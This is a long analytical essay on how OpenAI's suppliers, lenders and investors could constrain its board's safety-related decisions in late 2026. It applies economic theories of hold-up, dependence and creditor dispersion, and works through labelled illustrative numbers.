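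The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper needs its press every day, so the owner can demand more money and invent a breakdown if the publisher refuses. A threat to take the press away is believable even if doing so would break the contract, because the newspaper would suffer heavy losses before a court could help. Oliver Williamson had already described this problem as "ex post small numbers opportunism". Many firms may compete for a contract, but after signing it the two sides have few alternatives to each other.

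Book publishers are less exposed because they plan further ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the country. A buyer is therefore most exposed when it needs the service immediately and cannot get it elsewhere.

An exclusive contract protects one side from hold-up but exposes the other to it. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. According to Klein and colleagues, this encouraged Fisher to invest in specialised machines, since General Motors could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere. The exclusivity also gave Fisher room to overcharge, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%. Demand then grew far more than the companies had expected. General Motors thought the price too high, and Fisher refused to build plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Other economists have since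 disputed this history, but the problem it illustrates is real. Microsoft's exclusive contract with OpenAI protected Microsoft and exposed OpenAI in the same way.

A supplier may want its customer to have an alternative. Farrell and Gallini's *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988) showed that a monopolist with a new product can earn more by committing to later competition if customers face large set-up costs. Customers may not buy at all if they expect the monopolist to raise its price after they have paid those costs, and the prospect of a competitor reassures them. Customers considering Amazon's Trainium chips face this problem.

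A second source also has a drawback. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* analyses a buyer that keeps open the option of a new supplier. The option may lower the buyer's future costs, but it reduces the profit the existing supplier can expect. That supplier then has good reason to ask for firmer commitments before it builds anything. Take-or-pay contracts give it some of the security that exclusivity used to provide. They also limit what the buyer gains from alternatives, because a company that has signed such contracts with five suppliers owes money to all five, whichever one it prefers.

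### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson made alternatives part of his definition of dependence. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls as B can get it more easily elsewhere. One of his examples is a lender with several home builders as customers and no competitors. A second lender would reduce the first one's power over all the builders, even those who stayed with the first.

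In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) made dependence on outside resources the basis of a general theory of organisations. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, they considered how important a resource is, how few parties control it and who decides how it is allocated. Nvidia has this last kind of control, because it decides who gets new chips first.

Pfeffer and Salancik also noticed that an organisation can use one provider's demands as a reason to refuse another's, a tactic listed in the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part II*. Before April 2026, OpenAI could have told a cloud company that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft ruled out a request. A board with more counterparties has more such excuses, at least when their demands conflict.

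Emerson described two processes that weaken the case for using many suppliers. Weaker parties can form a coalition and act as one, which leaves the buyer dealing with a single counterparty again. A dependent party can also change its own values so that giving in hurts less. Emerson called this "cost reduction" and stressed that it leaves the party just as vulnerable to the next demand. If OpenAI's directors came to see every new data centre as part of the mission, they would feel less pressure from suppliers but depend on them just as much.

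He also insisted that two sides with equal power still have power over each other. *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) built on this by separating two quantities that earlier research had often treated as one. Power imbalance is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum. Suppose dependence runs from 0 to 10. If OpenAI and a supplier each score 9, the imbalance is zero and the mutual dependence is 18, so each has a lot of influence over the other and a strong interest in what the other decides. If each scores 2, the imbalance is still zero, but the mutual dependence is only 4, and either could leave without much trouble.

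Mutual dependence and power imbalance can have opposite effects. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, and found that mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers while power imbalance was an obstacle. A plausible reason is that the more powerful company has little to gain from giving up its advantage.

Having more power than a supplier is not always profitable either. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two American carmakers bought parts. The carmakers did better in relationships with high mutual dependence, partly because they and their suppliers worked together more and exchanged better information. They did worse where the supplier was the more dependent side. Piskorski and Casciaro, using profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992, found support for a similar prediction that when mutual dependence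 is high enough, the stronger side gets a larger share of a much smaller gain and ends up worse off than an equal partner would. OpenAI might therefore get less from a supplier it can dominate than from one it has to treat as an equal.

### Why several creditors are harder to deal with than one

A company that signs take-or-pay contracts resembles a borrower, because it owes fixed sums even if its plans change. In *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1996) asked how many creditors a borrower should have and found that the answer depends on why it might stop paying.

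Some managers could pay but refuse, hoping the creditors will settle for less. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, two creditors can extract more from the company in such a negotiation than one could, so the managers have less reason to refuse. But if the company cannot pay, having two creditors may prevent a deal that would have kept a valuable business alive. The best number of creditors balances these two effects.

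A pause for safety does not fit neatly into either case. OpenAI would be short of money because of its own decision, but its managers would not be trying to keep money they owed to creditors. Creditors might struggle to tell the difference, or might not care. The tough bargaining that deters dishonest managers would then also deter directors who wanted to slow down for good reasons.

Companies find it harder to renegotiate debt when they have more creditors. *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) cites research finding that the obstacles to a deal outside bankruptcy were usually substantial and grew with the number of creditors. One important reason is that individual creditors hold out. If six of seven creditors accept late payment, the company may have enough cash to pay the seventh on time, so each creditor would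 prefer to be the one that refuses.

Lenders can also influence who runs a company. *Private Debt and the Missing Lever of Corporate Governance* (Baird and Rasmussen, 2006) describes loan covenants, the conditions a borrower must keep meeting, as trip wires. The doughnut chain Krispy Kreme breached one when it failed to deliver its quarterly accounts. It needed its banks to waive the breach, and in return they required, among other things, that it dismiss its chief executive. A turnaround specialist took over in January 2005. Lenders can use this power while a company is solvent and still paying its debts.

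Baird and Rasmussen regard a bank's ability to replace a chief executive as a useful check on bad managers. It is less reassuring for a charity, because the bank wants repayment and has no duty to the charity's mission.

In their other main case, the number of creditors only partly explains how much power the creditors had. The clothing company Warnaco had unsecured loans from twenty banks, and its chief executive ran the business much as she liked. In 2000, after its debt had tripled to $1.5 billion in a year, Warnaco had to move its borrowing into a single facility controlled by a handful of banks. Those banks took almost all its assets as collateral and effectively controlled the company from then on. Warnaco's lenders became more powerful when there were fewer of them, but the collateral and the larger debt also contributed.

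It is unclear how often lenders still intervene in this way. *Reconsidering Creditor Governance In A Time Of Financial Alchemy* (McClane, 2020) found that lenders' interventions in corporate governance declined between 2008 and 2018. *The Credit Markets Go Dark* (Ellias and de Fontenay, 2026) predicts that private credit funds, which lend outside the public bond market, will influence everything from a firm's operations to its strategy. Such funds are among the possible lenders for OpenAI's Broadcom chips.

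### A worked example: five suppliers and spare capacity

A simple model shows when dispersion helps. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of OpenAI's position.

Suppose the value OpenAI gets from compute is the square root of the amount it has. Returns then diminish, which fits a company that drops its least valuable work first when it loses chips. If a supplier with a share *s* of the total leaves, OpenAI loses a fraction 1 − √(1 − *s*) of the value. It loses all of the value if a sole supplier leaves, about 11% if one of five equal suppliers leaves, and about 37% if a supplier with a 60% share leaves.

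Now suppose that OpenAI needs at least 90% of its contracted compute to operate. If one of five equal suppliers leaves, OpenAI has only 80% and has to stop. Each of the five is therefore pivotal, so five companies can shut OpenAI down, where only one could before.

The result changes again if OpenAI can manage with 75%:

| Supplier that leaves | Compute left | Value lost under the square-root rule | Can OpenAI operate if it needs 90%? | If it needs 75%? |
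|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only supplier | 0% | 100% | No | No |
| One of five equal suppliers | 80% | 11% | No | Yes |
| A supplier with 60% | 40% | 37% | No | No |
| A supplier with 10% | 90% | 5% | Only just | Yes |

A supplier is pivotal if it provides more compute than the buyer can do without. Adding suppliers without adding spare capacity can therefore make OpenAI's position worse, because several suppliers may then be pivotal instead of one.

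The number of suppliers still affects what a reserve costs. To survive the loss of any one of *n* equal suppliers, a buyer must contract for *n*/(*n* − 1) times what it needs. That is twice its needs with two suppliers, 125% with five and 111% with ten. If one supplier provides 60% of the contracted total, the buyer must contract for two and a half times its needs. Klein and colleagues described this kind of expense when they wrote that a publisher afraid of hold-up might pay for standby presses it would otherwise not want.

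OpenAI could also create a reserve by limiting free use of ChatGPT or postponing research, while still serving its paying customers. The 90% in the example is therefore partly a choice. Pfeffer and Salancik, in a passage quoted in Scott and Davis's textbook, argued that large organisations have more slack and so more time to respond to threats. But a large, fast-growing AI company may have no slack if it puts every new chip to work immediately.

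Suppliers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing to deliver in a given year. With one supplier, OpenAI has a 5% chance of having to stop. With five equal suppliers that fail independently, the chance is about 23% if OpenAI needs 90% of its compute, because any one failure is enough. If it needs only 75%, at least two must fail, and the chance falls to about 2%. But if all five depend on the same chip maker and always fail together, the chance is 5% in both cases, so the spare compute makes no difference.

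### Seven parties who must each agree

Shared causes have a different effect when OpenAI needs permission. Suppose it wants to postpone its payments and needs seven parties to agree. If each is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all seven agree is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. For that chance to reach 95%, each would have to be more than 99% likely to agree.

If all seven respond identically to the same information, the probability is 95%, the same as with one counterparty. If they respond identically half the time and decide independently the other half, it is about 82%. Seven banks that use the same forecast of OpenAI's revenue might therefore be easier to satisfy than seven that each make their own.

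Correlation between the parties' decisions also changes how a deal fails. When they decide independently, about 85% of failures involve only one refusal. OpenAI might be able to pay off that party, though others may refuse too if they expect the same treatment. When all seven react alike, agreement is more likely, but a failure means that all seven have refused and OpenAI has no friendly counterparty to turn to. The cause is then probably bad news about OpenAI itself.

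### When each would rather let another apply the pressure

Suppose instead that OpenAI's board has made a decision that its suppliers dislike, and that pressure from any one of them would reverse it. Applying pressure is costly, because it may involve legal fees and lost orders. Each supplier would therefore prefer that another do it.

Suppose the cost of acting is half of what a supplier would gain from the reversal. A sole supplier would certainly act. If there are seven suppliers, and all follow the same strategy without knowing what the others will do, each acts with a probability of about 11%. The chance that at least one of the other six will act is then exactly 50%, so waiting is worth as much as acting. The chance that at least one of the seven acts is about 55%, so pressure is less likely than with a sole supplier, even though all seven want the same thing.

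Bris and Welch (2001), in *The Optimal Concentration of Creditors*, make a similar distinction about debt. Dispersed creditors are strong when a company needs each of them to agree, but weak when one of them must act, because each leaves the work to the others. In 63 New York bankruptcy cases, they found that each additional secured creditor was associated with a recovery about one percentage point lower, as a share of the secured claims. This is weak evidence, since their statistical model explained only about 6% of the variation and they called the study a pilot. They also accept that dispersed creditors have more power in other situations, including the one Bolton and Scharfstein described.

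Free-riding is less likely to prevent action if one supplier has much more to lose than the rest. That supplier might act whatever the others did, even though they could benefit without helping. Creditors can also appoint an agent to act for all of them, as banks in a shared loan usually do. In either case, the group behaves more like a single counterparty.

Having many suppliers helps a board when it only needs them to do nothing, but hurts it when it needs their permission. One decision can involve both. If OpenAI stopped training a model, each supplier might wait for another to complain, but any of them could refuse if OpenAI later asked for easier payment terms.

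### Facts that would show which model fits

The most useful fact would be how much compute OpenAI could lose in a week and still serve its paying customers. One would have to compare that figure with each supplier's share of the machines running today, not its share of the signed contracts. One would also need to know how long OpenAI would take to replace each supplier and how much notice it would get.

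How hard it is to get consent depends more on the exact terms than on the number of counterparties. A loan that lets a majority of lenders approve a delay is much easier to renegotiate than one that requires all of them to agree, and some changes may need no approval. It would also help to know whether the contracts contain cross-default clauses, which let one creditor demand repayment because the borrower has failed to pay another. Such clauses can turn a dispute with one counterparty into a dispute with several.

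Shared chip makers, lenders or builders, or any means of coordinating, would be evidence that suppliers might react together. Judging whether one supplier would act alone requires comparing, separately for each kind of board decision, what it would lose from the decision with what it would lose by opposing it.

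## Who could press the board at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, Microsoft was probably still the only company whose withdrawal alone could stop OpenAI from operating. It had lost its exclusive rights, and Oracle had signed a larger contract, but most of the machines OpenAI was using seem to have been in Azure data centres. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash, which it did not have in November 2023. That money protected the directors from a sudden threat, but it covered only a small part of what the company had promised to pay for compute by 2030.

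### Microsoft: leverage or exposure?

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site that summarised the annual report. The figure includes Azure services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. It was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue, which Nadella said on the July earnings call had passed $331 billion. From July to September, OpenAI provided $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). As recently as March, Microsoft (2026) had reported that no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue.

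The $10 billion is even larger relative to OpenAI's finances. *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue that quarter was also $10 billion and its operating loss was $13.5 billion. OpenAI's costs were therefore about $23.5 billion, and roughly two fifths of that went to Microsoft. The fraction is approximate because the loss includes stock compensation and the two companies may record the same payment differently.

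If Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is still 20%, it made up about $2 billion of the $10 billion, which leaves $8 billion for Azure. Oracle's contract works out at about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so the six buildings Oracle had handed over at Abilene would cost OpenAI about $3 billion a quarter. CoreWeave and Amazon's first contract might add $2 billion. On these rough figures, OpenAI was spending $13 billion a quarter on compute, and Microsoft was supplying more than half of it. Microsoft holds only about a third of the signed contracts by value, but the other suppliers have not yet built most of what they promised.

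Microsoft remains a pivotal supplier because without it OpenAI would have less than half its machines and could hardly serve its customers. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's computing capacity should fall as Oracle and Amazon open new sites.

Microsoft has few other ways to press the board. By June it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest, so it has little left to withhold. Since April 2026 it has had no exclusive rights to enforce, though it keeps its licence until 2032 and a capped share of revenue until 2030.

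The size of Microsoft's stake is uncertain. Microsoft's filings still list about 27%, while Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated 23% after the funding round in early 2026. If the 27% dates from before the round, the lower figure is more likely, because OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (*OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, Bloomberg Law, 2026), which would have reduced every existing stake by about a seventh. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an unverified list of OpenAI's owners, gives 26.79%, but it adds little because, according to Parameter, its compiler seems to have relied on public filings and share sales. Either stake is too small for Microsoft to remove a director of OpenAI Group on its own.

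Microsoft has also become a direct competitor. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) reported that Microsoft had developed its own advanced models and that its revised contract left it free to compete. With those models, Microsoft has less to fear from a break with OpenAI. It also has an established research programme that any OpenAI staff it hired could join.

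But Microsoft has a lot to lose. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for 45% of its contracted future revenue, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an earnings call transcript. Asked about this, Microsoft's executives said the other 55% had grown 28% in a year and came from many industries. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Ehsan puts Microsoft's capital spending at roughly $170 billion for the calendar year and notes that Microsoft would need other tenants if OpenAI cut back.

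Microsoft could still survive losing OpenAI, although it would have a few bad years. Ehsan reports that Microsoft had an operating margin of 47% and $58 billion of operating cash flow in a single quarter. Azure's revenue grew 48%, which suggests that other customers would take at least some of the machines. OpenAI, by contrast, might have to shut down most of its services within days if Microsoft left.

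Microsoft therefore has leverage, but using it would be expensive. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, Microsoft's stake is worth about $290 billion to $340 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft around $30 billion on paper, three quarters of what it earns from OpenAI in a year at the current rate. Microsoft would not risk that loss over a minor disagreement, but its stake also gives it a strong reason to intervene if the directors make a decision that could cost it much more.

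### The counterparties compared

The table below rates each counterparty on the five kinds of pressure. "Large" means the threatened loss could by itself make the directors reverse a decision, "medium" means it would give them a serious reason to reverse it, and "small" means they could probably ignore it. These ratings are judgements. The times show how long the directors would have before they felt the effect.

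| Counterparty | Cut or delay supply | Withhold new money | Refuse consent | Hire staff | Sue | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Large; hours for a cut-off, months for a delay | Small | Small since April 2026 | Large for key researchers; days | Medium; months | Job offers in 2023, a price for consent in 2025, a threat to sue in 2026 |
| Oracle | Medium; hours at Abilene, months at new sites | None | Medium if OpenAI wants to pay later; weeks | Small | Medium; years | No known threat |
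| CoreWeave and its banks | Small; CoreWeave must give notice of unpaid bills | None | Medium if OpenAI wants to pay later; weeks | Small | Small | The banks agreed to contract changes in 2025 |
| Amazon | Small now, larger from 2027 | Medium in later rounds; months | Small | Medium; days | Small | Conditions on $35 billion until July 2026 |
| Google | Probably small, but the capacity is secret | None | None known | Medium; days | Small | No known threat |
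| Nvidia | Large for new capacity; months | Medium, because it can refuse further guarantees in Ohio | Small | Small | Small | No known threat |
| AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and TensorWave | Small; months | Small | Small | Small | Small | No known threat |
| SoftBank and financial investors | Small | Large; months | Small | None | Medium, more after a listing; years | Deadlines in 2024 and 2025, a lower share price in 2026 |

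Only Microsoft and the investors have a record of pressing OpenAI in public, and Microsoft has used three methods. The other suppliers may have made threats in private, since most of their contracts are secret and most are only a year or two old. No regulator or court has yet examined those relationships as closely as Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's.

Pressure through supply or hiring can hurt OpenAI within days, while pressure through money, consent or lawsuits takes weeks or longer. In the first month, the board therefore mainly has to worry about Microsoft and the staff, but it has to persuade almost everyone in the table if it wants to change the company's direction for years.

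### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Ehsan summarises. In February, it had planned to use $25 billion. Its data centres, its Jalapeño chip, a planned consumer device and stronger competition added to the overrun. It forecast revenue of $35 billion for the year, which would require about $13 billion of revenue in the last quarter. It expected to use another $40 billion of cash in 2027.

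OpenAI ended September with annualized net revenue of $50 billion, up 77% from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic was growing far faster, with third-quarter revenue up 1,127%.

At its 2027 rate of spending, OpenAI has enough cash for more than two years. In November 2023, it was reportedly still waiting for most of the money Microsoft had promised. The Information reported that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in 2026 also consisted of commitments, with SoftBank's $30 billion due in three payments by October. But most of the large payments should have arrived by now, so investors can no longer withhold them.

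OpenAI is much less secure over a longer period. Ehsan puts its compute commitments at about $750 billion through 2030. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and it spent all of that and all its cash on compute, it would have paid about $300 billion, or 40% of the total, by the end of 2030. The rest would have to come from growth, new investors or loans, unless suppliers agreed to accept less. OpenAI has little borrowing in place. In March it had an undrawn bank facility of about $4.7 billion, according to Converge Digest, which would cover about five weeks of its compute bills.

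Investors have become harder to convince. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured $11 billion. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), citing CNBC, put the total at $15 billion in mid-November. The larger figure may include pledges not yet paid, since Deutscher reports that investors wired $11 billion. Some existing backers questioned the valuation and how OpenAI had presented its annualised figures, and OpenAI gave them more time to join.

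These investors' influence on the board is indirect. No report suggests that they asked for a say in its decisions, and arguing about the price of shares is normal. But OpenAI plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and some investors warn that the listing could value the company below $1.25 trillion. Until then, any decision that makes growth look less certain may cost the company money while it is trying to raise more.

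A stock market listing would change who can press the board. OpenAI could sell shares to thousands of investors, so no single fund could delay its plans by setting a deadline. It would also have to publish much more about its contracts, which would help outsiders judge what management tells the directors. However, the share price would react to its decisions within minutes, and more stockholders could sue over ordinary business choices.

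### If the board dismissed the chief executive

If OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in early 2027 with as little explanation as the board gave in 2023, many employees might again threaten to resign. The directors would want to know who could hire those employees, and how quickly.

Microsoft could still make OpenAI's researchers the best offer. It has the chips, its own research group and a licence to OpenAI's models, so they could continue much of their work there. Google could offer its own chips and the Gemini models. Anthropic and Meta also have large research groups and plenty of compute. Anthropic is preparing to go public, so its shares could soon be easier for a new employee to sell than OpenAI's. It hopes for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though Deutscher reports that several of its investors think this is unrealistic.

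An individual researcher therefore has more choice than in 2023, but it would be harder for everyone to leave together. When investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion, Microsoft estimated that absorbing its staff would cost $25 billion. If the cost had risen in line with the valuation, it would now be more than $360 billion. That is probably too high, because employees have sold some shares and new investors have diluted the rest. But even half that would exceed what Microsoft spends on data centres and equipment in a year.

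No company is likely to promise a job to every OpenAI employee on those terms. One could afford to hire a few hundred key researchers, and their departure could still delay new models by many months. The rest of the staff would lose unvested shares if they left, but those shares could fall in value if they stayed and OpenAI lost its best people. Before a listing, many would probably sign a petition, since they would lose nothing by signing, and then wait to see what their colleagues did. After a listing, they could sell the shares they already owned and leave more easily.

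The suppliers would have no obvious right to stop supplying OpenAI. CoreWeave's published contract has no clause that depends on Altman, and Oracle or Microsoft would take a big legal risk by cutting off a customer that was paying its bills. One of the unpublished contracts may name him, so the directors should have their lawyers check those contracts before they vote.

Suppliers could more easily demand earlier payment. At the end of June 2026 OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about as much as Microsoft's average quarterly revenue from OpenAI that year. If the dismissal made Microsoft nervous, it might insist on payment in advance. Oracle and CoreWeave might then do the same, each hoping to reduce its own risk before the others did. The suppliers would not need to coordinate, just as investors did not when Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares fell together in October.

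OpenAI could afford to pay all its compute suppliers a quarter in advance, even if they all demanded it at once. That would take about $13 billion, an eighth of its cash. The directors could therefore wait weeks or months for people to calm down, whereas the board of 2023 gave way in five days. Cash would not guarantee that staff stayed, but it would let the company offer them large bonuses to do so.

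Suppliers would be less likely to act together on anything harsher. An agreement among competing cloud companies to boycott OpenAI would probably be illegal. Without an agreement, each would do better to keep earning money and let another company confront the board. Microsoft is the most likely to act alone, because it owns the largest outside stake and has the most revenue at risk. But it would probably act as it did in 2023, when it talked to the executives and offered some of them jobs while it kept supplying compute.

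New investors could react more strongly. Those who had not yet sent their money for the current round would probably withhold it, which would put up to $9 billion at risk if OpenAI has received only $11 billion. The listing would almost certainly be delayed. OpenAI could survive both, but employees and shareholders who had expected to sell in 2027 would be angry with the directors.

A board with a good explanation and a respected successor would therefore have a fair chance of making a dismissal last. The directors had neither in 2023, and more compute suppliers would not have changed that.

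### If the board delayed a model

Suppose the safety committee holds back a new model for six weeks. OpenAI pays about $1 billion a week for compute whether or not it releases the model, so the cost of the delay is the extra revenue the model would have brought in.

OpenAI's sales are forecast to grow from $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to $13 billion in the fourth, which requires weekly sales to rise by about $18 million every week. If the delay stopped that growth for six weeks, weekly sales would end up about $107 million lower than planned. As a rough estimate, OpenAI would lose about $1 billion in sales if it caught up over the following three months, or about $5 billion over a year if it stayed six weeks behind.

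Both estimates are too pessimistic because they assume that all growth depends on one model. New models do matter, though. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that growth had been slow in the first half of 2026 and had picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, according to Deutscher. He also credited its coding tools and its ChatGPT Work application.

A loss of $1 billion is about 1% of OpenAI's cash. Microsoft would lose perhaps $200 million of its revenue share, and Oracle, CoreWeave and the chip makers would lose nothing, so none of them would have much reason to object. Investors might object, because a 1% fall in OpenAI's valuation would cost shareholders $12.5 billion on paper, and a delay announced during a funding round or shortly before the listing could easily cause that. The Foundation would bear part of that loss, since it owns about a quarter of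 the company, or somewhat less after dilution.

So the directors can tolerate a short delay, and the safety committee has already obtained several. The directors would meet the most resistance to a delay in the months before the listing.

### If the board stopped larger training runs for a year

The board would be making a much bigger decision if it barred OpenAI from training larger models throughout 2027 but let it keep selling the ones it has.

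The cost depends on what OpenAI does with its training machines. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts for training. If it divides the rest of its compute in the same way, 40% goes to training. At late-2026 prices, OpenAI would spend about $400 million a week, or $20 billion a year, on training machines that it was not using for training. It could use some of them for safety research or to serve more customers, so it would not waste the whole sum.

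The larger loss would be in sales. Without the halt, if OpenAI's revenue kept growing by $3 billion every quarter, it would total $82 billion in 2027. If the halt left revenue flat at $13 billion a quarter, the total would be $52 billion, or $30 billion less. OpenAI expected to use $40 billion of cash in 2027 even with growth, so it would now use about $70 billion and have roughly $30 billion left at the end of the year.

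Revenue might hold up better than this, because OpenAI could improve its products without training a larger model. It could also do worse, since many customers would switch to Anthropic or Google if those companies' models became better than OpenAI's. But OpenAI could probably get through one year without asking any supplier for easier terms.

OpenAI could not get through a second year in the same way. On the same assumptions, the gap between planned and actual revenue in 2028 would be $78 billion, far more than the cash it had left. Its bills from Oracle would also be rising towards $60 billion a year. OpenAI would have to raise money from investors who had just watched it stop growing, or persuade its suppliers to wait for payment.

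A long halt would hurt the suppliers in different ways:

- Microsoft would lose about $6 billion of revenue share in the first year, though it might recover some of that later because a cap limits the total. It would lose more on its stake.
- Oracle would still receive its payments in 2027 but would have reason to doubt those due from 2028, and so would its lenders.
- CoreWeave's banks would be in a similar position, with a smaller sum at stake.
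- Nvidia could sell the chips to other customers as long as they were scarce.
- Amazon would lose on its OpenAI shares but might gain through Anthropic, in which it also owns a large stake.
- AMD would sell fewer chips, and OpenAI would have to wait longer for the AMD shares it earns by installing them.

The directors' legal position is strongest here, because the rule on safety decisions lets them disregard all these losses. Money would limit how long a halt could last. They could impose and pay for a one-year halt, but a longer one would need the agreement of the companies it harmed.

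Given these sums, a board that wanted to keep a two-year halt possible would have to insist, before OpenAI signed its next contracts, on larger cash reserves or a right to postpone payments. The Foundation has no veto over those contracts, so it would have to act through the directors it appoints to OpenAI Group.

### Would suppliers side with management?

There is a good argument that suppliers will usually support OpenAI's managers against its board. The managers negotiated the contracts, and suppliers know them and speak to them every day. Most suppliers have also spent money on the assumption that OpenAI will keep growing as its managers plan, so they have reason to support a chief executive who wants to build more over a board that wants to slow down.

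The events of 2023 fit this argument only in part. Microsoft's job offers helped Altman return, but the company had also publicly promised to work with both of the people the board chose to replace him. Nadella seems to have wanted OpenAI to keep producing models, whoever ran it. He supported Altman once it became clear that the staff would leave with him.

Suppliers generally care more about continuity than about one executive. Their contracts are with OpenAI Group, which would owe them the same money under a new chief executive who kept the building programme going. If Altman decided to stop training for two years, Oracle would object just as strongly as if the board had decided it. Suppliers want growth, so they side with management only when management wants growth and the board does not.

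Management and its suppliers also disagree. In March 2026 Microsoft threatened to sue over a deal OpenAI's managers had made with Amazon. If the board had wanted to stop that deal, it might have found an ally in Microsoft, though nothing suggests it wanted to.

The suppliers also differ in how they compete with OpenAI. Google would gain customers for Gemini if OpenAI slowed down. Microsoft now sells its own models, and Amazon both supplies Anthropic and owns part of it. Siegler describes technology companies' stakes in AI developers as hedges on their own AI work that are also meant to counter competitors' similar deals. A company with such a hedge loses less when one developer pauses. Oracle and CoreWeave have other large customers, including Meta, but no comparable stake in a competitor of OpenAI.

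Several suppliers also need OpenAI more than it needs them. OpenAI could replace TensorWave or Cerebras with some delay, but either company would lose its most important customer if OpenAI left. Oracle is in a similar position on a much larger scale. These companies would probably complain to management about a long halt and then accept new terms, because they could not easily find another buyer.

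The suppliers are not neutral, and the directors will usually hear their complaints through managers who have their own reasons to oppose a halt. The directors could correct for this by talking directly to the largest suppliers, which the 2023 board hardly did.

On balance, the argument is right about a long slowdown but much weaker about the dismissal of a chief executive, because suppliers would probably prefer a new chief executive who kept building to an existing one who stopped.

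### Is OpenAI too entangled to fail?

Some commentators go further and call OpenAI too entangled to fail. They argue that so many companies now own its shares, lend against its contracts or build for it that those companies would have to rescue it. A board that believed this could take more risks, because it would expect suppliers and investors to cover the losses.

OpenAI's suppliers depend on it to different degrees. Ehsan argues that Microsoft's profits would absorb a slowdown at OpenAI, and the same is true of Amazon and Nvidia. These three could afford to rescue OpenAI but would survive without doing so, and each would prefer that another paid. Oracle and the smaller suppliers depend on OpenAI's survival but have little money to spare for a rescue.

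A rescue is still quite likely if OpenAI runs short of cash while its products are selling well. Its models would be valuable to almost anyone, and Microsoft would not want to lose a stake worth around $300 billion. But a rescue would not protect the board's independence. Investors who put up tens of billions of dollars in an emergency would want conditions, and like Krispy Kreme's banks, they might insist on a new chief executive.

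Potential funders could not simply take control, because the Foundation would still have its special shares and vetoes. But the directors would be using those powers against the only people offering to fund OpenAI. The directors would have a better chance of keeping their powers if they negotiated while OpenAI still had a year or more of cash.
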